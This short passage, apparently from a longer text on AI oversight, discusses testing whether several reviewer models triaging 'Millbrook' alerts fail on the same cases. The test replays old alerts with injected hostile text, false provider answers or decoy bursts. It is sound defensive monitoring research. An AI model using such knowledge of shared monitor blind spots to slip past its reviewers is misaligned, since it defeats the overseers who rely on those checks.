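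Before relying on extra reviewer models, a team can partly test whether they make the same mistakes. It could replay old Millbrook alerts with hostile text added, false answers from one data provider or a burst of decoys, and record which cases each model gets wrong. If the same cases fool every model, adding another will raise the cost of each investigation without making a wrong dismissal much less likely.
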